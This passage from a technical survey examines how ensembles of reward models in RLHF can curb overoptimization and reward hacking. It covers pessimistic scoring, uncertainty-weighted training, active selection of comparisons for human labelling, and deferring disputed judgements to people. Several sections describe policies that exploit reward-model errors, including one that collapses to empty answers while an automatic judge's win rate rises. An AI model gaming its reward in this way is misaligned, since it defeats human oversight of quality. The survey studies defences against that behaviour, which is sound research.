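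RLHF fits this pattern because the set of labels is fixed and optimization leads to answers that the labels don't cover. Hahami and colleagues point out that the uncertainty in offline reinforcement learning is often about what an action will lead to, whereas in RLHF it is about the reward, because adding a word to a text always produces the same longer text.

The guarantee fails if every model overrates an answer, because the minimum then overrates it too and L(y) is no longer below the true quality q(y). If the models disagree about the quality of the best answer, L(y) can be far below q(y), so the guarantee permits a large loss. An offline learner is pessimistic because it can't find out what an untried action would do, but a developer with access to annotators can ask someone to read the disputed answer.

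### Early results with pessimistic ensembles

Coste and colleagues ran the first systematic test of these rules on language models in 2023. They used the same kind of simulation as Gao and colleagues, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 1.4 billion, and reward models of 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. In one version, they reversed a quarter of the training labels at random to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

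In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, five-member ensembles of the 44-million-parameter model raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. These gains are relative to the average result of the five members used singly, not to the best member. Each of the three rules produced most of the gain, but under heavy optimization with noisy labels, the mean overoptimized and the two pessimistic scores did not.

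In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic scores reduced overoptimization but needed a KL penalty to stop it completely. A penalty of 0.01 was enough, with no noticeable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which also held back real improvement. Ensembles of four or five reward models worked better than ensembles of three, with little sign of further gains from adding more. Most reasonable values of λ gave similar results.

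The researchers also tracked the variance of the members' scores during training on noisy labels. It grew to about 2.5 times its initial value when the policy trained on the mean, but only to about 1.2 times when it trained with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. The policy trained on the mean had moved towards answers that some members scored much higher than others did, and the penalty largely prevented this.

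These results were encouraging, but the test favoured ensembles. The reversed labels were random, so they contained no consistent mistake, such as a preference for length, that all five models could learn. Eisenstein and colleagues later found several flaws in responses that whole ensembles rewarded. The models were also tiny by current standards. The reward models stayed fixed during training, and Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles would still help if new labels arrived during that time.

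Wolf and colleagues studied that situation in a similar simulation with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each of four rounds, they collected labels for the current policy's answers to 1,000 prompts, trained a new reward model, and trained the policy again. They compared using only the latest reward model with combining all the models so far, either by taking the mean or minimum of their scores or by averaging their weights. They also varied which labels each new reward model was trained on, and using the labels from every round so far gave much better results than the alternatives. Overoptimization decreased from round to round, though for most methods the gains shrank after the third, and a little remained after the fourth under every design. Pooling the labels trains one model on people's judgments of earlier answers, which is more direct than recovering those judgments from several models'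 scores.

### A newer comparison of rules

Afrin and Shihab compared six ways of using five learned judges to choose among 32 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems. They set each rule's parameters on one group of problems and tested the rule on 120 others. The most any rule could have solved was 44, the number of test problems with at least one correct answer among the 32.

| Rule | Problems solved out of 120 |
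|---|---|
| Best single judge, chosen on other problems | 9 |
| CARE, which estimates hidden causes of shared error | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Weights based on the covariance of the judges' errors | 13 |

Each rule that beat the mean solved one more problem than the mean did. None of the differences was statistically significant, and every rule missed more than two-thirds of the problems it could have solved. The rules differed more in how much they overstated the quality of the answers they selected. The best single judge overstated it much more than the mean did. Of the alternatives, only the covariance weights did no worse than the mean.

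This test is too narrow to show that pessimism is useless. All the answers came from one model with 360 million parameters, which solved only about 3% of its attempts, so a moderate advantage would be hard to detect. Searching 32 answers is also mild optimization, with a KL divergence of about 2.5, compared with 8.4 for the 12,500 answers that Coste and colleagues searched. Their mean and pessimistic scores gave different results only when they searched many more than 32 answers. Afrin and Shihab also didn't train a policy on the scores, which is where pessimistic scores could help most.

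The two studies suggest that when optimization is modest, most of the benefit comes from using more than one reward model. A developer choosing among a few dozen answers has little reason to use anything more complicated than the mean score. The evidence for penalizing disagreement is better when optimization is strong and the reward models are noisy, but it comes from simulations with small models.

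### Disagreement as a brake on training

Some newer methods leave the score alone and use the uncertainty to control how far each answer can change the policy. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* multiplies the KL penalty by the variance of the reward models' scores. The policy maximizes

r̄(x, y) − σ²(x, y) · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where σ² is the variance for that answer. In the five-model example, the variance is 2.42 for A and 0.02 for B. Making A more likely would therefore cost 121 times as much as making B more likely by the same factor. The policy can still move towards A, but only slowly.

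The researchers trained ten reward models on the same comparisons, then used those models to train 80 small GPT-2 policies with this method and 80 with an ordinary KL penalty. A larger reward model then scored the results. The difference in average score, 0.34 against 0.31, wasn't statistically significant. But with this method, the variance between training runs was more than six times lower, and the share of policies that ended up worse than the starting policy fell from 29% to 5%.

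They repeated the experiment with two other policies and with prompted language models as judges. Each judge gave a range of scores, and they used the width of the range to measure uncertainty. The variance between runs was 2.5 to 9 times lower, again with no change in the average. The risk of ending up worse than at the start fell in all six settings, by between 5 percentage points (from 29% to 24%) and 29 percentage points (from 36% to 7%). As expected, the benefit shrank when all answers had similar variances, because the method then acts like an ordinary KL penalty.

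So the method makes training more predictable, which helps a developer who can afford only one training run, but it doesn't make the typical policy better. The paper's proof also assumes that errors average to zero and are independent from answer to answer, which excludes shared errors. The experiments with prompted judges treated the middle of each judge's range as the true quality, so they accounted for uncertainty in the judges but not bias.

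*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the answer. One overrated answer can distort the advantages of the whole group. In the paper's example, a prompt asks for a brief tip. A good short answer scores 8, but a long answer full of buzzwords scores 20 and pulls the average up to 9. The good answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the bad one gets +1.66, so training discourages the answer that followed the instruction.

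Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range for each score, with the width of the ranges adjusted on held-out data so that they contain the true rating 90% of the time. The method treats a wide range as noise and multiplies the advantage by

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance).

The signal variance is the variance of the group's scores minus the average noise variance. If an answer's noise variance equals the signal variance, its weight is one half. If its score is very uncertain, its weight is close to zero, and the answer hardly affects training in either direction.

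To test the ranges, Pan and colleagues checked how well the reward model predicted the ratings in the half of the test data where it was most certain. The figures below are shares of the variation in ratings that the predictions explained.

| How the half was chosen | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Least disagreement in an ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
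| Best earlier method | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| The new method | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

The improvement over the best earlier method is small. The weak result for ensembles is more striking. On this measure, selecting scores with low disagreement was only slightly better than chance at finding predictable ones. Disagreement still gave some information, since the squared error on HelpSteer fell by 29%. Pan and colleagues report results only for the reward model and leave fuller tests of policy training to later work. They also warn that the ranges may become unreliable as the policy moves away from the data used to adjust them, which is when the method would be most needed.

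Outside language models, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) describes a method that reduces rewards both where an ensemble disagrees and where annotators do. The method cut incidents of reward hacking by up to 93.6% in tests that ranged from simple grid worlds to simulated walking robots, all with simulated annotators. Singha assumes that the reward's error never exceeds a limit that rises with the two kinds of uncertainty, which rules out large errors where both the ensemble and the annotators agree. But reward models that have all learned the same mistake also agree, so the size of the reduction is weak evidence of how well the method would work with them.

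These methods also differ in how they treat a good answer that the reward models disagree about. A penalty on the score can make training discourage the answer. Weighting the KL penalty by the variance keeps the answer near its original probability, and Pan and colleagues' weighting gives it little weight in training. If the developer expects many disputed answers to be good, either of the last two methods is safer than penalizing the score.

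### What a penalty costs in oversight

Penalizing disagreement requires no human effort, which makes it attractive when labels are scarce. But it also steers the policy away from some good answers. Reward models tend to disagree about answers unlike their training data, and these include original solutions to problems as well as new tricks for earning reward. Suppose an excellent new answer has a mean score of 2 and a variance of 3, while a dull one has a mean of 0.6 and no variance. With λ = 0.5, the new answer scores 0.5 after the penalty and loses to the dull one, which still scores 0.6. If this happens throughout training, the policy learns to give answers similar to those the annotators have already seen.

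The penalty also makes disagreement less useful for monitoring. A developer who saw the variance stay low, as it did in Coste and colleagues' experiment, might conclude that the reward models were reliable when the policy had only learned to avoid answers they scored differently. The penalty doesn't discourage answers that every model overrates. It may even push the policy toward them, because it reduces the reward for errors that only some of the models make.

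In the five-model example, the penalized score selects B, but nobody learns whether the fifth model was right about A. If it was, the other four still have the fault that made them overrate A, and if it wasn't, its low scores will keep blocking answers like A. Similar prompts will produce the same disagreement, and the rule will settle it the same way each time.

A developer can reduce this problem by storing every member's scores along with the combined one, and by recording each case in which the mean and the penalized score select different answers. In these cases, the choice of rule changes what the user sees or what the policy learns. In the example, one person's comparison of A and B would be evidence about whether the penalty had prevented a mistake or caused one.

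## Asking people to label the comparisons the candidates dispute

An average or a pessimistic score resolves a disagreement between reward models without showing which of them was right. The developer can instead pay someone to compare the two answers, then retrain the models on the label. But labels are expensive. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, estimated that 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, would take one person more than four years of full-time work. Active learning is meant to reduce this cost by having an algorithm choose which items people label. It uses the labels to improve the models, whereas active model selection uses them only to rank finished models.

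### Query-by-committee

In *Query by Committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) proposed training several models, the committee, on the same labels and then requesting a label for the input on which the models disagree most.

"Query by Committee" used the high–low game as one of its two test problems. In this game, a hidden threshold lies between 0 and 1, and each label records whether a given number is above or below it. Suppose the labels so far show that the threshold is between 0.3 and 0.7. The thresholds in that range make up the version space, which is the set of hypotheses that fit all the labels. Labeling 0.5 would halve the version space whatever the label is, while labeling 0.1 would remove nothing, because all the remaining hypotheses predict the same label.

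If the hypotheses are equally probable and a share s of them predicts one of the two labels, the next label rules out a share 2s(1 − s) of them on average. That share is 50% for an even split, 32% for a four-to-one split, and zero when all the hypotheses agree.

Most version spaces are too complicated to divide exactly, so the committee serves as a sample of the hypotheses. In the simplest version, the algorithm draws two hypotheses at random from the version space, searches the unlabelled inputs for one on which they disagree, and requests its label. In the high–low game, each of these labels shrinks the interval to 60% of its current length on average, so about 0.6% of the original interval remains after ten labels. Labelling ten random numbers leaves about 17%, and reaching 0.6% takes about 330 random labels.

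Seung and colleagues showed that the committee's error falls exponentially with the number of labels, while the error from random inputs follows a much slower power law. Each committee query keeps providing a fixed amount of information, whereas random inputs increasingly have labels that the learner could already predict. The method saves labels but not computing, because the algorithm has to check many inputs for each label it requests. For example, when the interval has shrunk to 0.6%, two random hypotheses disagree on only about one number in 500.

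The exponential saving depends on strong assumptions. One of the hypotheses must be exactly right, and every label must be correct, because a single wrong label can permanently remove the right hypothesis. The committee must be a random sample of the version space, and the inputs must come from a fixed source. Reward modeling violates all of these assumptions. Reward models can share an error, annotators often disagree, and models fine-tuned from one network are not a random sample of the scoring rules that fit the labels. The source of the answers also changes as the policy trains.

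Label noise alone can remove most of the advantage of asking people about disputed comparisons. A perfectly reliable label carries up to one bit of information about which answer is better. A label that is right 75% of the time carries at most 0.19 bits, and one that is right 60% of the time carries at most 0.03 bits.

Greatly shrinking the version space also doesn't guarantee far fewer errors. Suppose a learner plays 100 separate high–low games and asks only about the first. Each label can halve the version space, but the predictions for the other 99 games don't improve. The equivalent mistake for a reward model would be to use every label on one type of prompt that users rarely write. Choosing among real inputs, rather than constructing the most informative input possible, makes this mistake less likely.

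### How much a label can tell the models apart

Houlsby and colleagues proposed a score that allows for noisy labels in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011). Let pⱼ be the probability that reward model j gives to a person preferring answer A, and let p̄ be the average over the models. The expected information from a label is

H(p̄) − average of H(pⱼ), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

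H is the entropy, in bits, of a yes-or-no outcome, which is one for a fair coin toss and zero for a certainty. The difference is the mutual information, which measures only the models' disagreement and excludes label noise. It is high when the individual models are confident but contradict one another.

This table compares the disputed pair in the five-model example with three invented pairs. The vote split is v(1 − v), where v is the share of models that score A higher.

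| Models' probabilities that a person prefers A | Average | Vote split | Information in a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77, 0.77, 0.82, 0.73, 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.25 bits |
| 0.63 from all five | 0.63 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 0.52, 0.52, 0.52, 0.48, 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.001 bits |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.69 bits |

Uncertainty sampling, a simpler and older method, requests a label for the item whose predicted probability is closest to 50%. It would choose the third pair, although the models all agree that the two answers are about equally good. It also can't distinguish the first pair from the second, because their averages are the same. If we count votes instead, the third and fourth pairs tie for the highest vote split, although a label for the third would reveal almost nothing about which models are right.

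To see what the 0.25 bits in the disputed pair mean in practice, suppose exactly one of the five models is right and each has a 20% chance of being that one. The fifth model's chance falls to under 3% if a person prefers A and rises to 50% if they prefer B. Even a preference for B wouldn't settle which model is right, because the other four models give B about a one-in-four chance of being chosen.

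In the 2011 experiments, the mutual-information score needed fewer labels on average than random choice, uncertainty-based methods, and committees of 2 and 100 members to reach the same accuracy. The tests included three preference tasks built from numerical datasets. But the models were Gaussian processes, statistical models with a formula for their own uncertainty. An ensemble of reward models can only estimate uncertainty from its handful of members.

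### From game controllers to language models

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues applied the committee idea to human preferences in simulated robot tasks and Atari games. They trained an ensemble of reward models and requested labels for the pairs of video clips on which the models' predictions differed most. Gleave and Irving report that this reduced the number of labels needed in about three-quarters of the tasks, but the benefit varied widely between tasks.

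Disagreement also did well in a later comparison on control tasks, where the learner had to choose its questions from old recordings. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested two sources of uncertainty, ensembles and dropout, with two scores, the vote split and mutual information. Choosing questions by ensemble disagreement worked best. Different random seeds were enough to make the ensemble's small networks diverse.

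Shin and colleagues also found that many standard tasks could not have revealed a difference between labelling methods, because policies trained with every reward set to zero or another constant did about as well as those trained on the true rewards. They therefore selected and designed tasks in which the reward mattered. Experiments with language models need the same precaution, because a method for choosing what to label can't show a benefit on tasks where better labels don't improve the results.

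Gleave and Irving tried the approach on language models with 417 million parameters. They took 92,858 comparisons of Reddit summaries that people had already labelled, hid the labels, and let an algorithm reveal 4,096 of them. At each step it drew 16 comparisons at random and chose one by one of these rules:

- at random;
- by uncertainty sampling;
- by the variance of the ensemble's probabilities;
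- by Thompson sampling, which picks a random member of the ensemble and takes the item to which that member gives the highest reward.

Over five repetitions, none of the other rules did significantly better than random choice. The result was the same with 1,024 labels and when the researchers tested the models on summaries of news articles.

Gleave and Irving also tested whether an ensemble's members disagreed more where the ensemble was more wrong. They trained one model on all the human labels and treated its probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels sampled from that model, so they could calculate the ensemble's exact error on every comparison. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and highest, at 0.36, with 42, so disagreement explained no more than 13% of the variation in error.

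The ensemble's average probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that people preferred answers given a 70% chance of winning about 70% of the time. So an ensemble can reliably estimate the total uncertainty in a label but still poorly identify which part of that uncertainty more labels would remove.

### Newer experiments

In 2024, Dwaracherla et al. and Melo et al. each reported gains from active learning with ensembles of small networks on top of a frozen language model. Dwaracherla et al. selected pairs by double Thompson sampling, which draws a random score for each answer from the range that is plausible under the ensemble. It picks the answer with the highest score, then draws again to pick a second answer to compare it with. This method tends to compare two answers that might both be the best.

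In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested this rule against several others on about 60,000 prompts. They generated 30 answers to each prompt with 30 open-weight models from 12 families. An ensemble of small networks on a frozen reward model estimated each answer's score and the uncertainty of that score. For each prompt, the selection rule picked two answers and a large Qwen model judged which was better. They retrained the ensemble after every 64 prompts.

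The researchers measured the value of the resulting labels by training a separate reward model on them and testing it on RewardBench 2. They also trained a policy on the same labels with DPO and tested it on four benchmarks. The table shows gains over the starting model in percentage points. The ratings are the judge's averages on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Rule | Pair it looks for | Ratings of preferred and rejected answers | Reward model | Policy |
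|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | 4.5 and 3.6 | +27.8 | +4.6 |
| InfoMax | The least certain winner | 3.7 and 3.2 | +29.7 | +1.6 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two answers that may be the best | 4.9 and 4.6 | +22.4 | +2.3 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | A likely best and a likely worst answer | 4.8 and 2.0 | +31.2 | +12.7 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible lead | 4.7 and 2.1 | +33.9 | +12.0 |

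InfoMax, the closest of these to query-by-committee, selects the pair with the widest range of plausible preference probabilities. Its labels improved reward models by 1.9 points over random choice, just under the 2 points that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant, but produced a worse policy. It mostly selected answers from small, older models, whose quality was erratic and therefore hard to predict.

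The two rules that select for large gaps in quality performed best, especially for policies. With labels on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these rules, the policy did better than with labels on 60,000 random pairs. The reduction in labels was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match one trained on the full dataset without active selection.

Even that advantage is uncertain. When the researchers repeated the process with five random seeds, reward models gained an average of 27.7 points with double reversed Thompson sampling and 28.2 with DeltaUCB, about the same as the 27.8 points with random choice. The higher figures in the table also come from settings that the researchers tuned separately for each active rule, while random choice has no settings to tune. The policy results held up much better, with average gains of 11.4 and 10.1 points over the five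 seeds.

*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that quality gaps matter for DPO. It used one reward model to score several answers to each prompt and measured how much the model's preference probabilities varied from pair to pair. Training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave better results than training on the whole UltraFeedback dataset. But this variance can be large even when every reward model agrees, for example if some answers to a prompt are harmful and others are clearly safe, so it measures how much a policy might learn from the labels rather than how much the reward models still have to learn.

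### Asking only when the winner is in doubt

Wide uncertainty doesn't always call for a label. If reward model scores put answer A between one and five points ahead of B, the size of the lead is very uncertain but the winner is not. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, therefore choose the pair with the largest value of

(margin of error) − |estimated lead|.

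They call this the remaining uncertainty, the amount by which the margin of error would have to shrink before the winner was clear. These three invented pairs show how it differs from other rules.

| Pair | Estimated lead | Margin of error | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A rule based only on the widest margin would choose pair 1, and uncertainty sampling would choose pair 3. Zhao and Jun's rule chooses pair 2, because its winner is uncertain and the models have a lot to learn about it.

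The difference can be large in theory. Suppose there are d unrelated questions, and the lead is one point on all but one of them, where it is ε. Zhao and Jun proved that always asking about the widest margin takes a number of labels proportional to d/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, while their rule takes a number proportional to d + 1/ε². With 100 questions and a smallest lead of 0.1, these expressions equal 10,000 and 200. Their rule needs fewer labels because it stops requesting them for the 99 easy questions once the winners are clear.

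They tested the rule on human comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They represented the answers with a frozen two-billion-parameter Gemma model and trained only a linear scoring layer on the labels, which arrived in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, the rule gave higher accuracy than random choice, uncertainty sampling and three other methods. A method that uses only the margin of error did well early but then fell behind. Uncertainty sampling nearly caught up after a slow start.

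The retrained reward models also picked better answers in best-of-8 selection, according to two larger reward models, but their advantage over some of the other methods was small enough to be chance. These gains are for a linear layer on fixed features, where a formula makes the margin of error easy to calculate. A developer who fine-tunes the whole network has no such formula.

The rule tries to identify the winner of every pair and treats all winners as equally important. But a person prefers an answer with a lead of 0.1 only 52.5% of the time, so distinguishing that pair from a tie takes about 1,500 labels. Users would gain little from those labels because the two answers are almost equally good. The rule also ignores whether a clear winner leads by one point or five, which can matter in reinforcement learning.

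### A negative result with fresh answers

Fixed collections of comparisons may contain few informative pairs, so active learning might do better with answers from the policy in training. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this with online DPO, in which the policy keeps generating answers, a judge labels pairs of them, and the labels update the policy. The paper compared random choice with a rule that first selects the prompts on which the policy's answers are least predictable, then selects the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, a score that DPO derives from the policy's probabilities.

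On harmlessness prompts, the researchers measured how often a judge preferred the trained policy's answers to those of the starting policy.

| Judge | Policy | Random choice | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Llama, 3 billion parameters | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen, 1.7 billion | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma, 2 billion | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| Skywork reward model | Llama, 3 billion | 77.1% | 72.7% |
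| Skywork reward model | Qwen, 1.7 billion | 60.9% | 61.5% |
| Skywork reward model | Gemma, 2 billion | 73.6% | 72.7% |

Active selection was never clearly better than random choice in these six settings, and each round of labelling and training took about 181 seconds instead of 9. It did prevent some failures with weaker judges. When the Gemma policy trained on labels from an older reward model, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 12.4 percentage points with random choice, because some runs collapsed, but by 0.4 points with active selection.

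Automatic labels can miss a policy's collapse. In the study, one policy's answers to 16 test prompts shrank from an average of 206 characters to nothing, while its win rate according to the judge rose above 70%. Anyone who checked a few of the answers would have noticed that they were empty.

Oh and colleagues tested only one active learning rule, and it didn't use disagreement between reward models. So their result is evidence against a popular way of choosing which comparisons to label, but not directly against query-by-committee.

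### Why the results conflict

The experiments with language models differ in so many ways that no single factor separates the successes from the failures.

| Experiment | Pairs selected | Source of the answers | Source of the labels | Result compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Largest disagreement | Fixed collection | People | No gain |
| Melikidze and colleagues, InfoMax | Least certain winner | 30 models | Language model | No clear gain for reward models, worse policies |
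| Melikidze and colleagues, gap rules | Large likely gap in quality | 30 models | Language model | Uncertain gain for reward models, much better policies |
| Zhao and Jun | Winner in doubt | Fixed collection | People | More accurate reward models |
| Oh and colleagues | Unpredictable prompts, large gap | Policy in training | Reward models and language models | No gain in win rate |

Gleave and Irving suspected that their ensemble members were too alike because they shared a pretrained model. The small networks in the control tasks were trained from scratch and gave better results, which fits this explanation. Eisenstein and colleagues' results with separate pretraining also fit it. But none of the experiments in the table used separately pretrained reward models, so the explanation has not been tested directly.

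Similarity is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. If disagreement and error follow a normal distribution with a correlation of 0.36, the most disputed of 16 comparisons has an error about 0.6 standard deviations above average. That signal is weak but should still be better than choosing at random. Zhao and Jun also got a benefit from a single frozen network by calculating uncertainty differently. A shared starting model makes disagreement less informative but doesn't prevent active learning from working.

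Label noise is a good explanation for why uncertainty sampling failed. In Gleave and Irving's data, some comparisons were much noisier than others, and uncertainty sampling favours the noisiest. Choosing comparisons by disagreement is supposed to avoid this problem, yet it did no better. Noise could still have hidden a small benefit by making each label less informative.

Selection seems to help more when answers are clearly right or wrong. *COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) compared rules for choosing which preference pairs to verify on school mathematics problems. After four rounds of training, a model that started at 23.5% accuracy reached 34.6% with random choice and 39.4% with the best of the earlier active methods. This evidence is only suggestive, because both the task and the noise differ in this comparison.

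How varied the answers are may matter more than whether they are fixed or fresh, because a selection rule can't find an informative pair in a pool of similar answers. Zhao and Jun had success with a fixed collection, while Oh and colleagues had none with fresh answers. Oh and colleagues selected pairs with large gaps, as Melikidze and colleagues did, but they chose among answers from one policy, while Melikidze and colleagues chose among answers from 30 models. When Melikidze and colleagues kept only the 15 largest models, the results became much worse. A pool of the five largest and five smallest did almost as well as all 30.

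Choosing comparisons at random is also a strong alternative. It covers prompts in the same proportions as a test set drawn from the same source, and it doesn't fill the training data with one kind of difficult case. Melikidze and colleagues kept much of this coverage by selecting one pair for every prompt. Oh and colleagues' rule dropped whole prompts, which may have reduced the variety of the data.

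There may also have been little room for a better choice of 4,096 labels to improve accuracy. Gleave and Irving's 417-million-parameter models reached only about 62% accuracy on Reddit summaries even when trained on all the labels, and guessing would achieve 50%.

Accuracy on ordinary comparisons may also be the wrong measure of whether these labels reduce overoptimization. If reward models seriously dispute only 4% of a test set, correcting every mistake in that part can raise accuracy by at most 4 points, but a policy in training may produce a much larger share of disputed answers. A more suitable experiment would take disputed answers from a policy as it trains, have people label them, retrain the reward models, and check whether the policy's quality then peaks later or higher. Wolf and colleagues' simulation came close by labelling new answers in every round, but it didn't compare ways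 of choosing which answers to label.

Some studies used AI judges to label comparisons, which makes it harder to draw conclusions about human effort. The type of label doesn't by itself explain why the results conflict, since the table contains successes and failures with both AI and human labels. But a benefit with an AI judge shows only that a model learned that judge's preferences from fewer examples, and those preferences may differ from people's. In one check, the judge in ActiveUltraFeedback agreed with people on 62.7% of comparisons. If the judge and the reward models share an error, asking the judge about more disputed pairs won't reveal it.

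### What disagreement never asks about

A developer with five candidates could reasonably ask a person to label the disputed comparison between A and B. The label would give some evidence about which candidate to trust, and the person's reasons might reveal a fault, such as a preference for a confident tone. The weak results above are a reason not to spend the whole budget on disputed comparisons, at least until the developer has tested whether labeling them works better than labeling randomly chosen ones on the same task.

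Even with a large and varied ensemble, query-by-committee would rank the comparisons that all the models get wrong in the same way last for labeling, because the models don't disagree about them. Retraining on disputed comparisons may correct some of these shared errors by accident.

Xu and colleagues reserve some human labels for problems on which the model seems certain. Their method has a language model solve each problem several times and measures how often it reaches the same final answer. People check the problems with the least consistent answers. They also check some problems with consistent answers, if the model's internal representations of them are furthest from its representations of problems it has already solved correctly. The full method also trains on the model's own consistent answers, so the extra checks account for only part of the gain when it raised accuracy in the mathematics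 test to 43.6%.

The same idea could apply to reward models, although Xu and colleagues used repeated answers from one model instead of an ensemble. Measuring how far each answer is from the labelled data could identify unusual answers for a person to review, even when all five reward models give them high scores.

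## Deferring a disputed judgement to a person or a stronger judge

When reward models disagree, a developer can defer to a person or a stronger AI judge, whose verdict replaces the models' scores for that case. In the five-model example, the developer asks someone to compare A and B and goes with that person's choice. The verdict is useful immediately, whether or not anyone retrains the models afterwards, whereas a label bought for retraining helps later, by making the models' scores for other answers more accurate.

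One verdict can both settle the current case and improve the reward model's later scores, but the best items to send to the judge differ for these two purposes. A label on a common type of prompt may improve thousands of later scores even if little depends on the current answer. Deferral makes sense when the current decision matters and the judge is more likely than the reward model to get it right.

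### When asking is worth the cost

Suppose the reward model has a probability m of picking the worse answer, a mistake costs L, and asking costs c. If the judge never made mistakes, the developer should defer whenever mL is greater than c. If the judge has a probability h of getting the same item wrong, asking is worthwhile when

(m − h) · L > c.

The five models together give A a 63% chance of being preferred. Suppose nearly everyone would choose the same answer, so the doubt is all model uncertainty about which one. If the 63% is well calibrated, choosing A is a mistake 37% of the time. A reviewer who is wrong 5% of the time cuts that risk by 32 percentage points, so a $1 review pays for itself if a mistake costs more than about $3.

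Now suppose the doubt comes entirely from label noise, and the models correctly estimate that 63% of people prefer A. Choosing A satisfies the next user 63% of the time. If the developer instead pays one randomly chosen annotator to decide, the annotator picks A 63% of the time and B 37% of the time, which satisfies the next user only 53% of the time (0.63² + 0.37²).

The oldest version of the cost rule, which C. K. Chow studied in 1970, sets a fixed cost c for declining to predict, as a fraction of the cost of a mistake, and has the model predict only when it is at least 1 − c confident. This threshold is the same no matter who answers when the model declines. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) argued that the decision should also depend on the strengths and weaknesses of the person who takes over, and called this approach "learning to defer". In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to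 an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved that, if asking carries no penalty and all mistakes are equally bad, the best rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right on the item.

They also showed how to learn this rule by adding "defer" to the model's possible outputs. The training loss for each item is

−log p(correct answer) − [expert was right] · log p(defer),

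where the bracket is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. With enough data, the outputs become proportional to the true probability of each answer and the expert's chance of being right. For an item with probabilities of 63% and 37% and an expert who is right 80% of the time, the three outputs are 35%, 21% and 44%, so the model defers. If the expert is right only 55% of the time, "defer" falls to 35%, below the 41% for the first answer.

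A classifier can do better when it is trained together with the rule that decides when to defer to an expert. In an example from Mozannar and Sontag, the expert is always right about the larger of two groups of items, and the classifier is too simple to handle both groups. It does badly on both when trained alone, but training it with the deferral rule lets it specialize in the smaller group. The expert then handles most of the items, so a developer with few reviewers would have to penalize deferral during training.

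An expert may have information that the model lacks. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) points out that such an expert could outperform even the best possible classifier. Some disagreements that look like label noise are therefore worth deferring. If annotators split over an answer because few of them checked its citation, a reviewer can settle the matter by looking it up. But a reviewer has nothing to look up when annotators split over whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift.

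A learned deferral rule needs examples of the expert's decisions, and collecting them adds to the cost. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) notes that most earlier work assumes these examples are already available and leaves out this cost.

### Answering only when every consistent rule agrees

Selective classification addresses the same problem without modelling the expert. The system may decline to answer, and researchers measure its coverage (the share of items it answers) and its risk (its error rate on those items). El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, asked how much a system can answer if it must never be wrong. Under their strategy, the system answers only when every hypothesis that fits all the labels gives the same answer.

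If the true rule is one of the hypotheses, every answer is correct, because the true rule agrees with every answer the system gives. No strategy that guarantees zero errors can answer more often. In the high–low game, if the labels place the threshold between 0.3 and 0.7, the system answers for every number outside that range and declines the rest. If the numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its coverage is 60%.

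*Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) links selective classification to active learning, since one classic active learner requests labels in the same region where the selective classifier declines to answer. But a system that defers has to pass on every input that arrives from that region, while an active learner can choose the most useful one.

El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that, for a finite set of F hypotheses and m labels, the share of items declined is at most proportional to (F + log(1/δ))/m with probability 1 − δ. No such general limit exists for infinitely many hypotheses, and they constructed a case in which even a simple linear classifier must decline every item to be sure of making no mistakes. Coverage, the share of items not declined, can still be high for some kinds of data, such as a mixture of normal distributions.

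An ensemble only approximates this strategy, because its members are a small sample of the scoring rules that fit the labels. If 20% of those rules would give A a low score, there is a 33% chance that none of five rules drawn at random would do so. The chance may be higher for five reward models trained from the same starting point.

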